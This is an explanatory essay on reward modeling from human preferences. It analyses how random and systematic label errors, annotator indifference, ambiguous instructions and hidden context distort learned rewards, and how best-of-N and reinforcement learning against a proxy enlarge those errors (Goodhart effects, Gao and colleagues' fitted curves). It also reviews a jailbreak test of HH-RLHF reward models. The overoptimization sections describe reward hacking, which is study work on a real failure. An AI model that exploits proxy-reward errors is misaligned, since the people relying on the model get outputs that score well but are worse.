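When the flip rate exceeds 50%, the learned reward reverses the true order. Suppose that 5% of pairs contain a fluent falsehood that misleads annotators 70% of the time, and that no other labels flip. The average flip rate is 3.5%, but on the misleading pairs a true reward difference of 2 becomes −0.63, so the reward model learns to score the falsehood higher. Random flips at a rate of 40%, more than ten times the average in this example, would not reverse the order of any pair, given enough direct comparisons.

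### One label per pair and a flexible model

These calculations assume many labels for each pair, but most preference datasets have about one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* contrasts a public leaderboard, which had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chat models, with a typical reward-modeling dataset, which has about half as many comparisons as answers. In such a dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to learn from what different answers have in common.

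A single label records only A or B, so it can't show a preference of 73%. The Bradley-Terry loss on that label keeps falling as the score difference grows in the recorded direction. A model flexible enough to treat every pair separately will therefore exceed the 1.39 limit. When 20% of labels are flipped, it will learn large score differences in the right direction for most training pairs and equally large ones in the wrong direction for the rest.

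A reward model doesn't need much flexibility to memorize labels. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting its final layer amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors. In the language model Mistral 7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the final layer alone can fit any 4,096 labels, right or wrong, if the difference vectors are linearly independent. Developers usually train the other layers too. Citing others' experiments, Xu and colleagues say that neural networks learn general patterns first and fit the noisy examples later, which would make long training riskier than short training.

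A wrong label also affects pairs that nobody labeled. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, derive this effect for the case where training changes only the final layer. Each training comparison shifts the score difference of every other comparison in proportion to how similar the model's internal representations of the two prompts are. A wrong label therefore does the most damage to comparisons whose prompts the model represents similarly, but correct labels on those comparisons also do the most to offset it.

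Random flips do less damage when the dataset contains more similar comparisons. Suppose that annotators would otherwise always be right, and that the reward model learns the majority label among similar comparisons. With one comparison, the majority is wrong 20% of the time at a 20% flip rate and 40% of the time at a 40% rate. With five comparisons, it is wrong 6% and 32% of the time. With 51, the error rates are practically zero and about 7%. Random flips can therefore leave consistent errors in the sparse parts of a dataset even when the reward model is accurate overall.

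### Im and Li's theorem

Im and Li study how often a language model ranks a new pair of answers wrongly after training on data with some labels flipped. Their result covers DPO and several related methods. In their setup, the model represents each prompt as a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and the points form two equally large clusters. Every prompt has the same two possible answers, as with yes-or-no questions. The correct answer is the same for all prompts within a cluster but differs between the two clusters. Each training label is flipped independently with probability e.

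The theorem gives a threshold for the flip rate:

e ≤ 1/2 − K √(ln N / N)

Here N is the number of comparisons, and K is smaller when the clusters are tighter and further apart. Below this threshold, with high probability, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most

c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

where d is the number of dimensions, γ measures how tight the clusters are, and c is a constant. The limit on the error doesn't contain e at all. Flips reduce the room for error during training, but until they reach the threshold the guarantee is as good as with clean labels. Solving the threshold for N gives the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule again, apart from a logarithm.

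The expected error behaves differently near a flip rate of 50%, where Im and Li show that it approaches one half almost linearly. It must equal one half at 50% because flipping every label would produce a model with exactly opposite rankings, so the expected error at a flip rate of e is one minus the expected error at 1 − e.

They checked these predictions in simulations and by training Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to judge statements that express a particular attitude. Models stayed accurate at higher flip rates when they represented the two kinds of statement as further apart. This separation depended on the model as well as the data, so the same flip rate can harm one model more than another. For statements about removing safety precautions, the separation was 3.3 in the 3-billion-parameter model, 5.1 in the larger one, and 7.2 in a version of the larger one trained to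 follow instructions, which was also the most robust.

The experiments support the general pattern better than they support the theorem's exact conditions. The theorem requires the cluster centers to be more than 156 degrees apart, but it also limits how far apart they can be for a given number of comparisons, N. Both conditions can hold only if N is above e²⁴, or about 26 billion. The second condition only simplifies an error term, so a revised proof might not need it. Even without it, the theorem requires more than ten million comparisons before it allows any flips, because of the constants in the threshold, while the simulations used between 200 and 2,000.

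Other assumptions are doubtful for chat assistants. Annotators usually compare long answers that differ from prompt to prompt, not the same two short ones. The theorem covers only the early steps of training, before a model has had much chance to memorize wrong labels. It also bounds only the share of pairs ranked wrongly, for pairs from the same distribution as the training data. The gap between learned and intended reward depends on the size of the errors and on answers that become common only after optimization.

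Im and Li suggest that if the flip rate varies from sample to sample, the theorem still holds for the average rate. That is reasonable when the variation is unrelated to the content. In the earlier example of fluent falsehoods, the average rate was 3.5%, even though the labels for some pairs were usually wrong.

### When more labels close the gap

More labels reduce the errors from random flips and Bradley-Terry noise if the new comparisons are close to the answers that matter and the reward model averages over them instead of memorizing them. Ten thousand more recipe comparisons will do little to reduce errors on medical questions if the dataset has few of those. Extra labels also won't undo the compression from random flips, but a developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it.

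Taking a majority vote over more labels makes the result worse on pairs that mislead most annotators. If each annotator has a 70% chance of choosing the fluent but false response, a majority vote of five is wrong 84% of the time, and one of 25 is wrong 98% of the time.

To tell random mistakes from shared ones, a developer can train one reward model on half of the labels and another on all of them, then compare both with expert labels on the same held-out pairs. Random mistakes should cause fewer errors in the second model. Errors that stay the same or become more confident probably come from something the annotators share, and more labels from the same people under the same instructions are unlikely to remove them.

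## How indifference and unclear instructions change the learned reward

Many labelling interfaces require a choice even from annotators who have no preference. For a given pair, let q be the share of annotators who choose at random, and let p be the probability that each of the others chooses answer A:

observed preference for A = (1 − q)p + q/2

If a fraction q of annotators choose at random, the random-flip formula applies with a flip rate of q/2. For example, if 40% choose at random, the effect is the same as flipping 20% of the labels. Reward differences shrink, but the better answer still wins most comparisons.

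When annotators have no preference and guess, the harm depends on why they have none. Guessing between two equally good thank-you notes does no harm. But if annotators can't follow either of two legal arguments, guessing shrinks the difference in learned reward between them, even though one may be much better. Such pairs are probably concentrated in specialist subjects, so the reward model would undervalue quality there.

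A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chat assistants to use memory, gives a rough idea of how common guessing might be. Ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If every inconsistency came from pairs on which they guessed both times, they guessed on 64% of the pairs. This estimate is high because people also make mistakes and change their minds, and because participants could answer "about the same" instead of guessing. Consistency was low when participants had called an answer only slightly better, so the researchers tested their models only on pairs with a "much better" choice.

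### When indifferent annotators fall back on a cue

Annotators without a preference may not choose at random. Some will pick the longer answer because it looks like more work. Suppose that annotators who have a preference choose the longer of two answers 45% of the time, so the shorter one is slightly better. Another 40% of annotators have no preference, and they choose the longer answer with probability 0.7:

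observed preference for the longer answer = 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.55

With the length habit, 55% of labels contradict the true reward, compared with the 47% that would have done so with coin flips. This small increase in the noise rate makes the reward model rank the pair in the wrong order.

| True advantage of the longer answer | Learned, 40% coin flips | Learned, 40% fall back on length |
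|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.99 | −0.61 |
| −0.5 | −0.30 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.44 |

Under these assumptions, a shorter answer gets the higher learned score only if it is better by more than about 0.55, and more labels won't change that threshold.

When indifferent raters choose answers based on a cue, the cue affects the learned reward only if the reward model can detect it. If the answers are shuffled, a habit of clicking on the left produces random labels. But length, headings and a confident tone are visible in the text, so the reward model can learn to reward them.

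There is some evidence that annotators respond to length. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, found that human annotators slightly favoured the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. They had no significant preference for either position. The comparison doesn't separate annotators who wanted more detail from those who had no preference and let length decide.

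Instructions can tell annotators to fall back on style. The guide in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) tells them to judge correctness first, and to consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the answers are otherwise tied. It also lets them declare a tie. Without that option, they would have to choose between equally correct answers by style. A reward model that can't check correctness might then learn that style predicts the labels, and reward style in wrong answers too.

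### Two readings of one instruction

An ambiguous instruction can produce wrong labels from careful annotators with firm preferences. Imagine a requester who asks for "a good summary" and means a brief one. Of the annotators, 60% take "good" to mean thorough and 40% take it to mean brief, and each follows their own reading 90% of the time. When they compare a brief summary with a thorough one, the brief summary wins

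0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42%

of the comparisons. The learned reward puts the thorough summary ahead by 0.32.

More labels make the wrong ranking more certain, as they do when fluent falsehoods mislead most annotators. With 101 labels, the majority favours the thorough summary 95% of the time.

Greater care would make the error larger. If annotators followed their own reading every time, the brief summary would win only 40% of comparisons, and the learned difference in the wrong direction would grow from 0.32 to 0.41. If they followed it only 70% of the time, the brief summary would win 46%. Random slips therefore make the error smaller in this case, an exception to the claim that more noise widens the gap.

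Taking a majority vote before training makes the error worse. With five annotators per pair, the brief summary wins the vote 35% of the time, so a reward model trained on the votes learns a reward difference of 0.61 in the wrong direction, nearly twice as large as before.

### How a reward model combines different annotators

The summary example has only two answers. With three or more, the learned ranking can differ even from what most annotators chose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as an annotator's identity, income or reading of the instructions. The paper proves that when hidden context affects the labels, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by *Borda count*, a score from voting theory that here means the average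 probability that annotators prefer an answer to each alternative.

We can add a third summary to the example that is brief but clumsy. The 60% who want thoroughness rank the three, from best to worst, as thorough, brief, clumsy. The 40% who want brevity rank them as brief, clumsy, thorough. For simplicity, everyone now follows their own ranking without mistakes.

| Summary | Wins against thorough | Wins against brief | Wins against clumsy | Average |
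|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Brief | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Clumsy | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The thorough summary beats each of the others in a direct comparison, but the brief one has the highest average win rate. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these percentages gives scores of 1.55 for the brief summary, 1.24 for the thorough one and 0 for the clumsy one. These scores imply that annotators prefer the brief summary to the thorough one 58% of the time, but they do so only 40% of the time. The model can only approximate the three percentages because it gives each summary a single score.

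The requester wanted a brief summary, so the learned ranking is right, but only by luck. Suppose instead that the third summary is thorough but rambling, and everyone prefers the plain thorough summary to it. The thorough summary then averages 80% and the brief one 40%. The ranking of these two summaries reverses, even though the summaries, the annotators and their readings are the same, because it depends on which other answers the developer included.

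The result also depends on annotators' honesty. In the first version, the 60% could make the thorough summary rank first by falsely claiming to prefer the clumsy summary to the brief one. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives annotators this kind of incentive to misreport.

The Borda count can also be read as a percentile, the share of all answers that a given answer beats in each hidden context, averaged over the contexts. This measure ignores strength of feeling, because an answer that someone finds disastrous can have the same percentile as one they find slightly worse than the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If including the information lowers the reward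 by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%, the average reward rises by 1.2 points. But answers that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

A simulation from the same paper has a more extreme result. The options are numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its own number to everyone, while an option from 0.8 up is worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability, depending on the hidden context. Every option's average value is therefore its own number, and option 1 is the best. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count instead of these averages. By that count, option 1 scores 0.55, less than every option between 0.45 and 0.8.

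The learned reward ranks answers in the same order as their average reward if the variation caused by hidden context is independent from answer to answer, has the same distribution for all of them and is reasonably well behaved. Variation from mood and inattention may come close to meeting these conditions, but variation from different readings of an instruction doesn't, because each reading favours whole classes of answers. Even with unlimited labels, no algorithm can always recover this order from comparisons alone, since different sets of underlying rewards can produce the same choices.

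The Borda theorem assumes that annotators compare every pair of answers equally often and that the reward model can give each answer any score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats earlier work's warning that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write a vast number of related answers and changes as developers collect data. For real reward models, the theorem is more useful as evidence of what can go wrong than as a formula for predicting scores.

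### Divided pairs in real datasets

*Diverging Preferences* examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers called a pair divided if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided.

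They then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes, allowing more than one per pair.

| Cause (selected) | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

In one underspecified task, a user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). One answer played the server by describing itself as robust and scalable, and the other displayed a database prompt where the user could enter a command. If the samples are representative, underspecified tasks contribute to disagreement on about 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

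The full share due to ambiguity is probably larger. *Diverging Preferences* classifies verbosity as style, but if neither the user nor the instructions specify how much detail to give, annotators have to decide for themselves, as in the summary example.

The paper concludes that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. The evidence is suggestive, but the samples were small, and the researchers inferred the causes from the text. Two answers nearly always differ in length, so it is easy to attribute a disagreement to verbosity afterwards. Ruling out carelessness or indifference would require asking the same annotators again.

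When annotators are divided over which of two answers is better, a reward model should ideally give both answers similar scores. The researchers trained several reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out examples per dataset. For one model, trained on aggregated labels to predict HelpSteer2 ratings, the average score difference was 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed, 1.22 on divided pairs, and 1.34 on pairs where annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions.

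They also tested whether a small score difference could identify a divided pair. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller score difference than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, so a small difference did not indicate disagreement. Training on every individual label instead of the majority vote did not fix this. With only a few labels per pair, a reward model probably relies on features that worked on other pairs, such as more detail.

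Language models used as judges had the same problem. With a standard judging prompt, one declared a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs that annotators disagreed about and on 73% of the pairs they agreed about. On underspecified prompts, a judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to answers that asked what the user meant. Replacing human annotators with such a judge would therefore hide the ambiguity and add a preference for covering several interpretations over asking for clarification.

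### Unclear and conflicting labelling instructions

Developers can create ambiguity themselves by describing the task unclearly. Zhang, Guo and colleagues' *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) lists unclear task descriptions as one of four main causes of disagreement about toxic comments, along with differences between raters, problems in the comments and chance. It distinguishes disagreement that shrinks when raters get more context, expertise or time from disagreement that remains. *Beyond Consensus* also links unclear guidelines to inconsistent labels, and notes that the same text can be clear under one task description and ambiguous under another.

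Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of training a reward model on comparisons made under two sets of instructions, without labels showing which set applied. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and honesty and the other half by harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe and one harmful answer.

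| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched annotators' helpfulness choices |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model preferred the harmful answer on a quarter of the prompts, without any annotator having to make a mistake. Annotators who privately interpret one instruction in two ways would have a similar effect, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note, but nobody would have a record of which interpretation each annotator followed. The experiment doesn't test the Borda theorem, because many other ways of averaging the two goals would also give an intermediate result.

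Conflicting labels can also teach a reward model to rely on irrelevant cues such as text format. This tended to happen in early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models from curated preference data, when the data mixed pairs with opposite preferences. A plausible explanation is that opposite labels cancel out on the quality that annotators disagree about, so the reward model lowers its loss by using whatever else predicts their choices. For example, if annotators prefer the more thorough response half the time but the one with bullet points 55% of the time, the model learns to reward bullet points.

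The project reports much better reward models from data that was well structured, verified and collected under clear protocols. These improvements were made together, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from clearer instructions. The project also found that some preferences remain ill-defined even under a structured protocol.

### Small errors in the assumed annotator

Every method of learning a reward from people assumes some model of how they choose. Indifference and ambiguity both make one such model, Bradley-Terry, wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much a small error in the assumed model can distort the learned reward. It covers learning from demonstrations, where a person acts and the system infers the goal, rather than learning from comparisons.

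Their first result is that when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, a tiny error in the model of the demonstrator can cause a large error in the learned reward. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible demonstrator who differs from the model by as little as one likes in every situation, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, yet the squared error in the learned reward parameters is more than half of the largest possible value. The proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. For example, a very narrow peak of probability at 12.37 degrees hardly affects the distribution of steering angles, but it makes a recorded turn of 12.37 degrees much more likely. This can change which reward best explains the recording.

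Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice. One is even less likely when the feedback consists of comparisons, because a label has only two possible values and its distribution therefore can't contain a narrow peak.

Their second result limits the damage under an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the logarithm of the probability of any observed action must curve downward as the reward parameters change, by at least a fixed amount c. Hong and colleagues explain the intuition with ice cream: if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, increasing the reward of chocolate should never make them choose vanilla. The result is then

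average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the real and assumed choices

so halving the error in the model of the person halves the limit. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption. But in gridworlds and a lunar landing game, with simulated biases and with real human demonstrations, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

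The formula, applied loosely to comparisons, gives very different values for the two examples above. In the length example, the assumed preference for the longer answer was 45% and the real one was 55%, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. The learned difference was wrong by 0.4, enough to reverse a close pair but not to promote a terrible answer. In the summary example, a requester who assumed that everyone wanted brevity would expect the brief summary to win 90% of comparisons, but it won 42%. The divergence there is 0.70 nats, so the formula offers little protection.

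An average divergence, like an average flip rate, can hide such cases. If 5% of comparisons are like the summary pair and the rest fit the model, the average divergence is only 0.035 nats. When the reward has several parameters, strong log-concavity doesn't hold for individual comparisons, because each comparison gives information about only one combination of the parameters.

### Two worlds with the same labels

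Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, tries to prove how many labels a learner needs when feedback is misleading on some cases. A fraction α of cases are "hard". There are two possible worlds, + and −, whose true rewards differ only on the hard cases. In world +, labels on hard cases favour the better action with probability 1/2 + ε. In world −, they favour it with probability 1/2 − ε, so annotators are wrong more often than right. On the other cases, labels are coin flips. The learner doesn't know which world it is in. The paper's main theorem states that after n labels, the reward lost in the worse of the two worlds is at least

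(γ/4) × e^(−nακ), with κ = 4ε · atanh(2ε)

where γ is the average reward at stake on the hard cases.

Gaikwad claims in the abstract on the paper's listing page that any learner needs exponentially many samples. The theorem doesn't support this, because its lower limit shrinks exponentially as the number of labels grows. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the limit falls to 1% of γ after about 800 labels, then halves with roughly every 170 more.

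The definition of the worlds has a more serious problem. The paper's simulated example has two actions, and world − reverses both which action is better on every hard case and the bias of the labels, so the two reversals cancel. If the first action is better in world +, labels favour it with probability 1/2 + ε. In world −, the second action is better and labels favour it with probability 1/2 − ε, so they still favour the first with probability 1/2 + ε. The label distributions are therefore the same in both worlds, and the divergence between them is zero instead of κ.

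The learner then cannot distinguish the two worlds, however many labels it gets. Any choice it makes on a hard case is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its losses in the two worlds add up to γ, and the larger one is at least γ/2. After 1,000 labels with the values above, the theorem's lower bound is about 0.4% of γ, while the real minimum is still 50%. The theorem's inequality holds in this example, but it badly understates the loss, and its dependence on n, α and ε is meaningless here.

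Gaikwad's proposed solution fails for the same reason. The paper offers a proof that a learner who can identify the hard cases needs only a modest number of labels. The proof relies on a majority vote on those cases to show which world the learner is in, but the vote gives the same result in both. Knowing where annotators are unreliable doesn't help unless the learner also knows which way they err, for example from a few hard cases with verified answers. The paper describes simulations for testing its claims but gives no results.

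If labels favoured the better action in both worlds, the theorem's calculation would work, but the feedback would be noisy, not misleading. The corrected example is more useful. It repeats the summary problem, in which annotators prefer the thorough summary 58% of the time whether the requester wanted a thorough one or a brief one, so the labels can't be used to tell which kind the requester wanted.

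### Disagreement as information

Many researchers object to treating all of this disagreement as noise. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on earlier work in language processing to argue that disagreement can reflect ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and differences in values. On this view, combining the labels determines which interpretations the model learns about. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that, for toxicity, the right thing to predict may be the share of raters who find a comment toxic.

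In *CleanRM*, a method for correcting noisy feedback, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) contrast two pairs of answers. In the first, the user asked to reschedule something for 10 AM, and one answer changed the time to 2 PM, which is plainly an error. In the second, one answer offers practical help and the other offers empathy. Pan and colleagues say that both are appropriate and that neither quality is always more important. Their method still assumes that one true preference exists, and in their example, votes for empathy count as noise around a true preference for practical help. The method relies on a small set of "clean" labels to estimate the noise, so whoever supplies those labels decides which preference counts as true.

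If a requester wanted a brief summary, the 58% who chose the thorough one were wrong by that requester's standard. But the requester can still use the split as a sign that the instruction was unclear. If the requests come from many users who want different things, the labels may be a fair sample of what they want, and no single ranking will suit all of them.

A standard reward model discards most of this information. Annotators could choose the thorough summary 58% of the time because they all lean slightly toward it, because they are split 60–40 between two readings, as in the example, or because 16% always choose it while the other 84% guess. The learned difference is 0.32 in all three cases. Asking the same people twice would distinguish the cases, since they would repeat their choices 51% of the time in the first, 82% in the second and 58% in the third. Only the second case calls for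 a clearer instruction.

The third case also limits the objection. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, standard training relies on three assumptions: each person has a preference, the task captures it, and combining the answers recovers the truth. Defenders of disagreement mostly challenge the last assumption. But if the first is false, the label doesn't reflect a perspective that could be preserved.

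## Predicting how optimization enlarges reward errors

A reward model's overestimates and underestimates can cancel out when averaged over the answers a model ordinarily writes. Optimization upsets that balance because it favours answers with high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

### Choosing the best of N by a noisy score

Suppose the true rewards of a model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance v. The system writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

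Let a be the average highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for N = 10 and 2.51 for N = 100. The proxy rewards have a standard deviation of √(1 + v), so the chosen answer's average proxy reward is a√(1 + v). The true reward accounts for 1/(1 + v) of the variance in the proxy, and Gao and colleagues prove that it accounts for the same share of the chosen answer's score. Therefore

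true reward = a / √(1 + v)

overstatement = a × v / √(1 + v)

For the best of 100 answers, this gives:

| Error variance v | Random pairs the proxy ranks wrongly | Proxy reward | True reward | Overstatement | Loss compared with choosing by true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15% | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 25% | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 35% | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 | 1.39 |

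With v = 1 and 10 answers to choose from, the proxy reward is 2.18 and the true reward is 1.09, so the overstatement is 1.09, down from 1.77 with 100 answers. The effects of noise and selection multiply, so going from 10 answers to 100 makes the overstatement 1.6 times as large at any noise level, and raising v from 0.25 to 1 makes it 3.2 times as large for any number of answers.

We can combine the model with the earlier rule that randomly flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies the error variance by 1/(1 − 2e)². Suppose the error variance is 0.04 with clean labels, and the developer corrects for the compression that flips cause.

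| Flip rate | Error variance | Overstatement, best of 10 | Overstatement, best of 100 | True reward, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 2.46 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 2.38 |
| 40% | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

A 20% flip rate lowers the true reward by 3% in this example, and a 40% rate lowers it by 28%. With ten times as many labels, the error variance at a 40% flip rate would be 0.1, and the true reward would be back to 2.39.

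The overstatement in these tables exists only because the proxy reward is treated as the true reward. A developer who knows v can divide every score by 1 + v to get the best estimate of each answer's true reward. With v = 1 and N = 100, the chosen answer's average score is then 1.77, which equals its average true reward. But the division doesn't change which answer has the highest score, so the loss of 0.73 remains.

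In this model, true reward equals a/√(1 + v), which increases with N because a does, however large the error variance v is. A noisier proxy only makes the increase smaller.

### What makes the true reward fall

When the true reward and the proxy reward are jointly normal, the average true reward is a straight-line function of the proxy reward, so correlating the errors with the true reward can't by itself make it rise and then fall. The line slopes downward only if the two rewards are negatively correlated. For the true reward to rise and then fall, the relation between the two must be different among the highest-scoring answers.

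*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The proxy reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that the preference data happened to favour.

| Output | Share of the starting model's outputs | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
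| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The proxy correlates well with true acceptability (0.88) on the starting model's outputs. Mild optimization mainly replaces B with A, and average acceptability rises from 0.74 to a peak of about 0.86 at a KL divergence of 0.6 nats. Stronger optimization replaces A with C, whose proxy reward is 0.02 higher. Average acceptability falls back to 0.74 by 1.1 nats and approaches 0.4 as the model comes to write only C.

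A small share of wrong labels can create such an output. C appears in about 4% of random pairs, so even if annotators wrongly preferred it every time, they would add less than four percentage points to the noise rate. The fluent falsehoods described earlier could have this effect.

Selecting more strictly on a proxy can also lower the average true reward when the proxy's errors don't favour bad answers on average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a proxy whose average error is zero at every level of true reward. True rewards follow a standard normal distribution. Answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 get a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, and the others get no error. Answers with a proxy reward of at least 1 have an average true reward of 0.74. Raising the threshold to 4 lowers that average to 0.32, because almost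 all the answers above it are mediocre ones with large positive errors.

As the threshold rises without limit, the average true reward turns upward again and approaches 1, not zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because the better of the mediocre answers need smaller errors in their favor to pass. Their point still holds, since the true reward would grow without limit if the errors were independent of it. Case-dependent label noise could produce this pattern by leaving larger reward errors on some kinds of answer than on others.

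Even independent errors can make true reward fall as optimization increases if a few of them are very large. Suppose the proxy is perfect except that it adds 10 to a random 1% of answers. The answer it scores highest out of 20 has an average true reward of 1.54, since most sets of 20 contain no overrated answer. Out of 200, the average drops to 0.83, because there are usually a few overrated answers and the system picks the best of those. Out of 1,000, about ten are overrated, and the average recovers to 1.50 because the system has more of them to choose from.

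There is no such lasting recovery if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. However many answers the system samples, a still larger error may turn up. Kwa and colleagues assume that the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of the true reward, and that the true reward has sufficiently lighter tails. (Their proof needs a slightly stronger condition than heavy tails.) They prove that as the proxy threshold rises, the average true reward of answers above it returns to the starting model's average. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

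A KL penalty doesn't stop optimization from greatly enlarging reward errors if the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose that, under the starting model, the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. A model that raises the chance of an error above 1,000 to 1% has an average error of at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of an error above a million to one in 100,000 also gives an average error of at least 10, at only 0.0003 nats. If the errors instead followed a standard normal distribution, raising their average by 10 would take 50 nats. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can therefore have an enormous proxy reward while remaining almost identical to the starting model, so its true reward is no better.

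The theorem shows that such models exist, not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think training with an ordinary KL penalty would more likely increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence, in which case the true reward could increase too. They also note that a bounded or light-tailed reward function prevents the problem.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal. Scores of random strings also looked light-tailed for the smaller model but were ambiguous for the larger one. A search for extreme scores found only modest ones, all from extremely improbable strings. Producing the highest-scoring of these strings 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

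This evidence concerns the whole reward, not the error alone, and a better search could still find extreme values. But it makes heavy tails an unlikely explanation for the falls that other researchers have measured, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on the true reward.

### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measured the fall and fitted formulas to it. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. For most experiments, they trained each proxy on 90,000 comparisons and optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against it. With d as the square root of the KL divergence and R as the gain in gold reward over the starting model, they found

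best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

In the best-of-N formula, α is the gain per unit of d at the start of optimization, and β is the rate at which this gain shrinks as d grows. Under ideal optimization, the normal model above would give α = √(2/(1 + v)) and β = 0, so the gain would be a straight line in d. A positive β bends the line downward. The gain is largest at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β, and is gone at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the position of the peak, not its height.)

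For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 after 4 nats of optimization, which is equivalent to picking the best of about 150 answers. If β doubles, the gain peaks at 0.5 after 1 nat, or the best of about 6.

For reinforcement learning, α is instead the gain at d = 1, and β sets how much the gain per unit of d drops each time d is multiplied by a fixed factor. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues note that the formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

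They chose both formulas for their fit to the data, not because a theory predicted them. But the best-of-N formula, which they chose using data up to N = 1,000, accurately predicted the gold reward up to N = 60,000. As the proxies grew larger, β fell smoothly for both methods. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, so the larger proxies did better only because their gains eroded more slowly.

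A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty in reinforcement learning acted like stopping training earlier and did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence.

Gao and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of error. The first comes from selecting on random noise, as in the normal model, and they measure it by the difference between the slope of the proxy curve and α. The second appears when optimization produces answers unlike those in the training data, and they attribute β mainly to it. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data but stop being better beyond some length that only the optimized model reaches.

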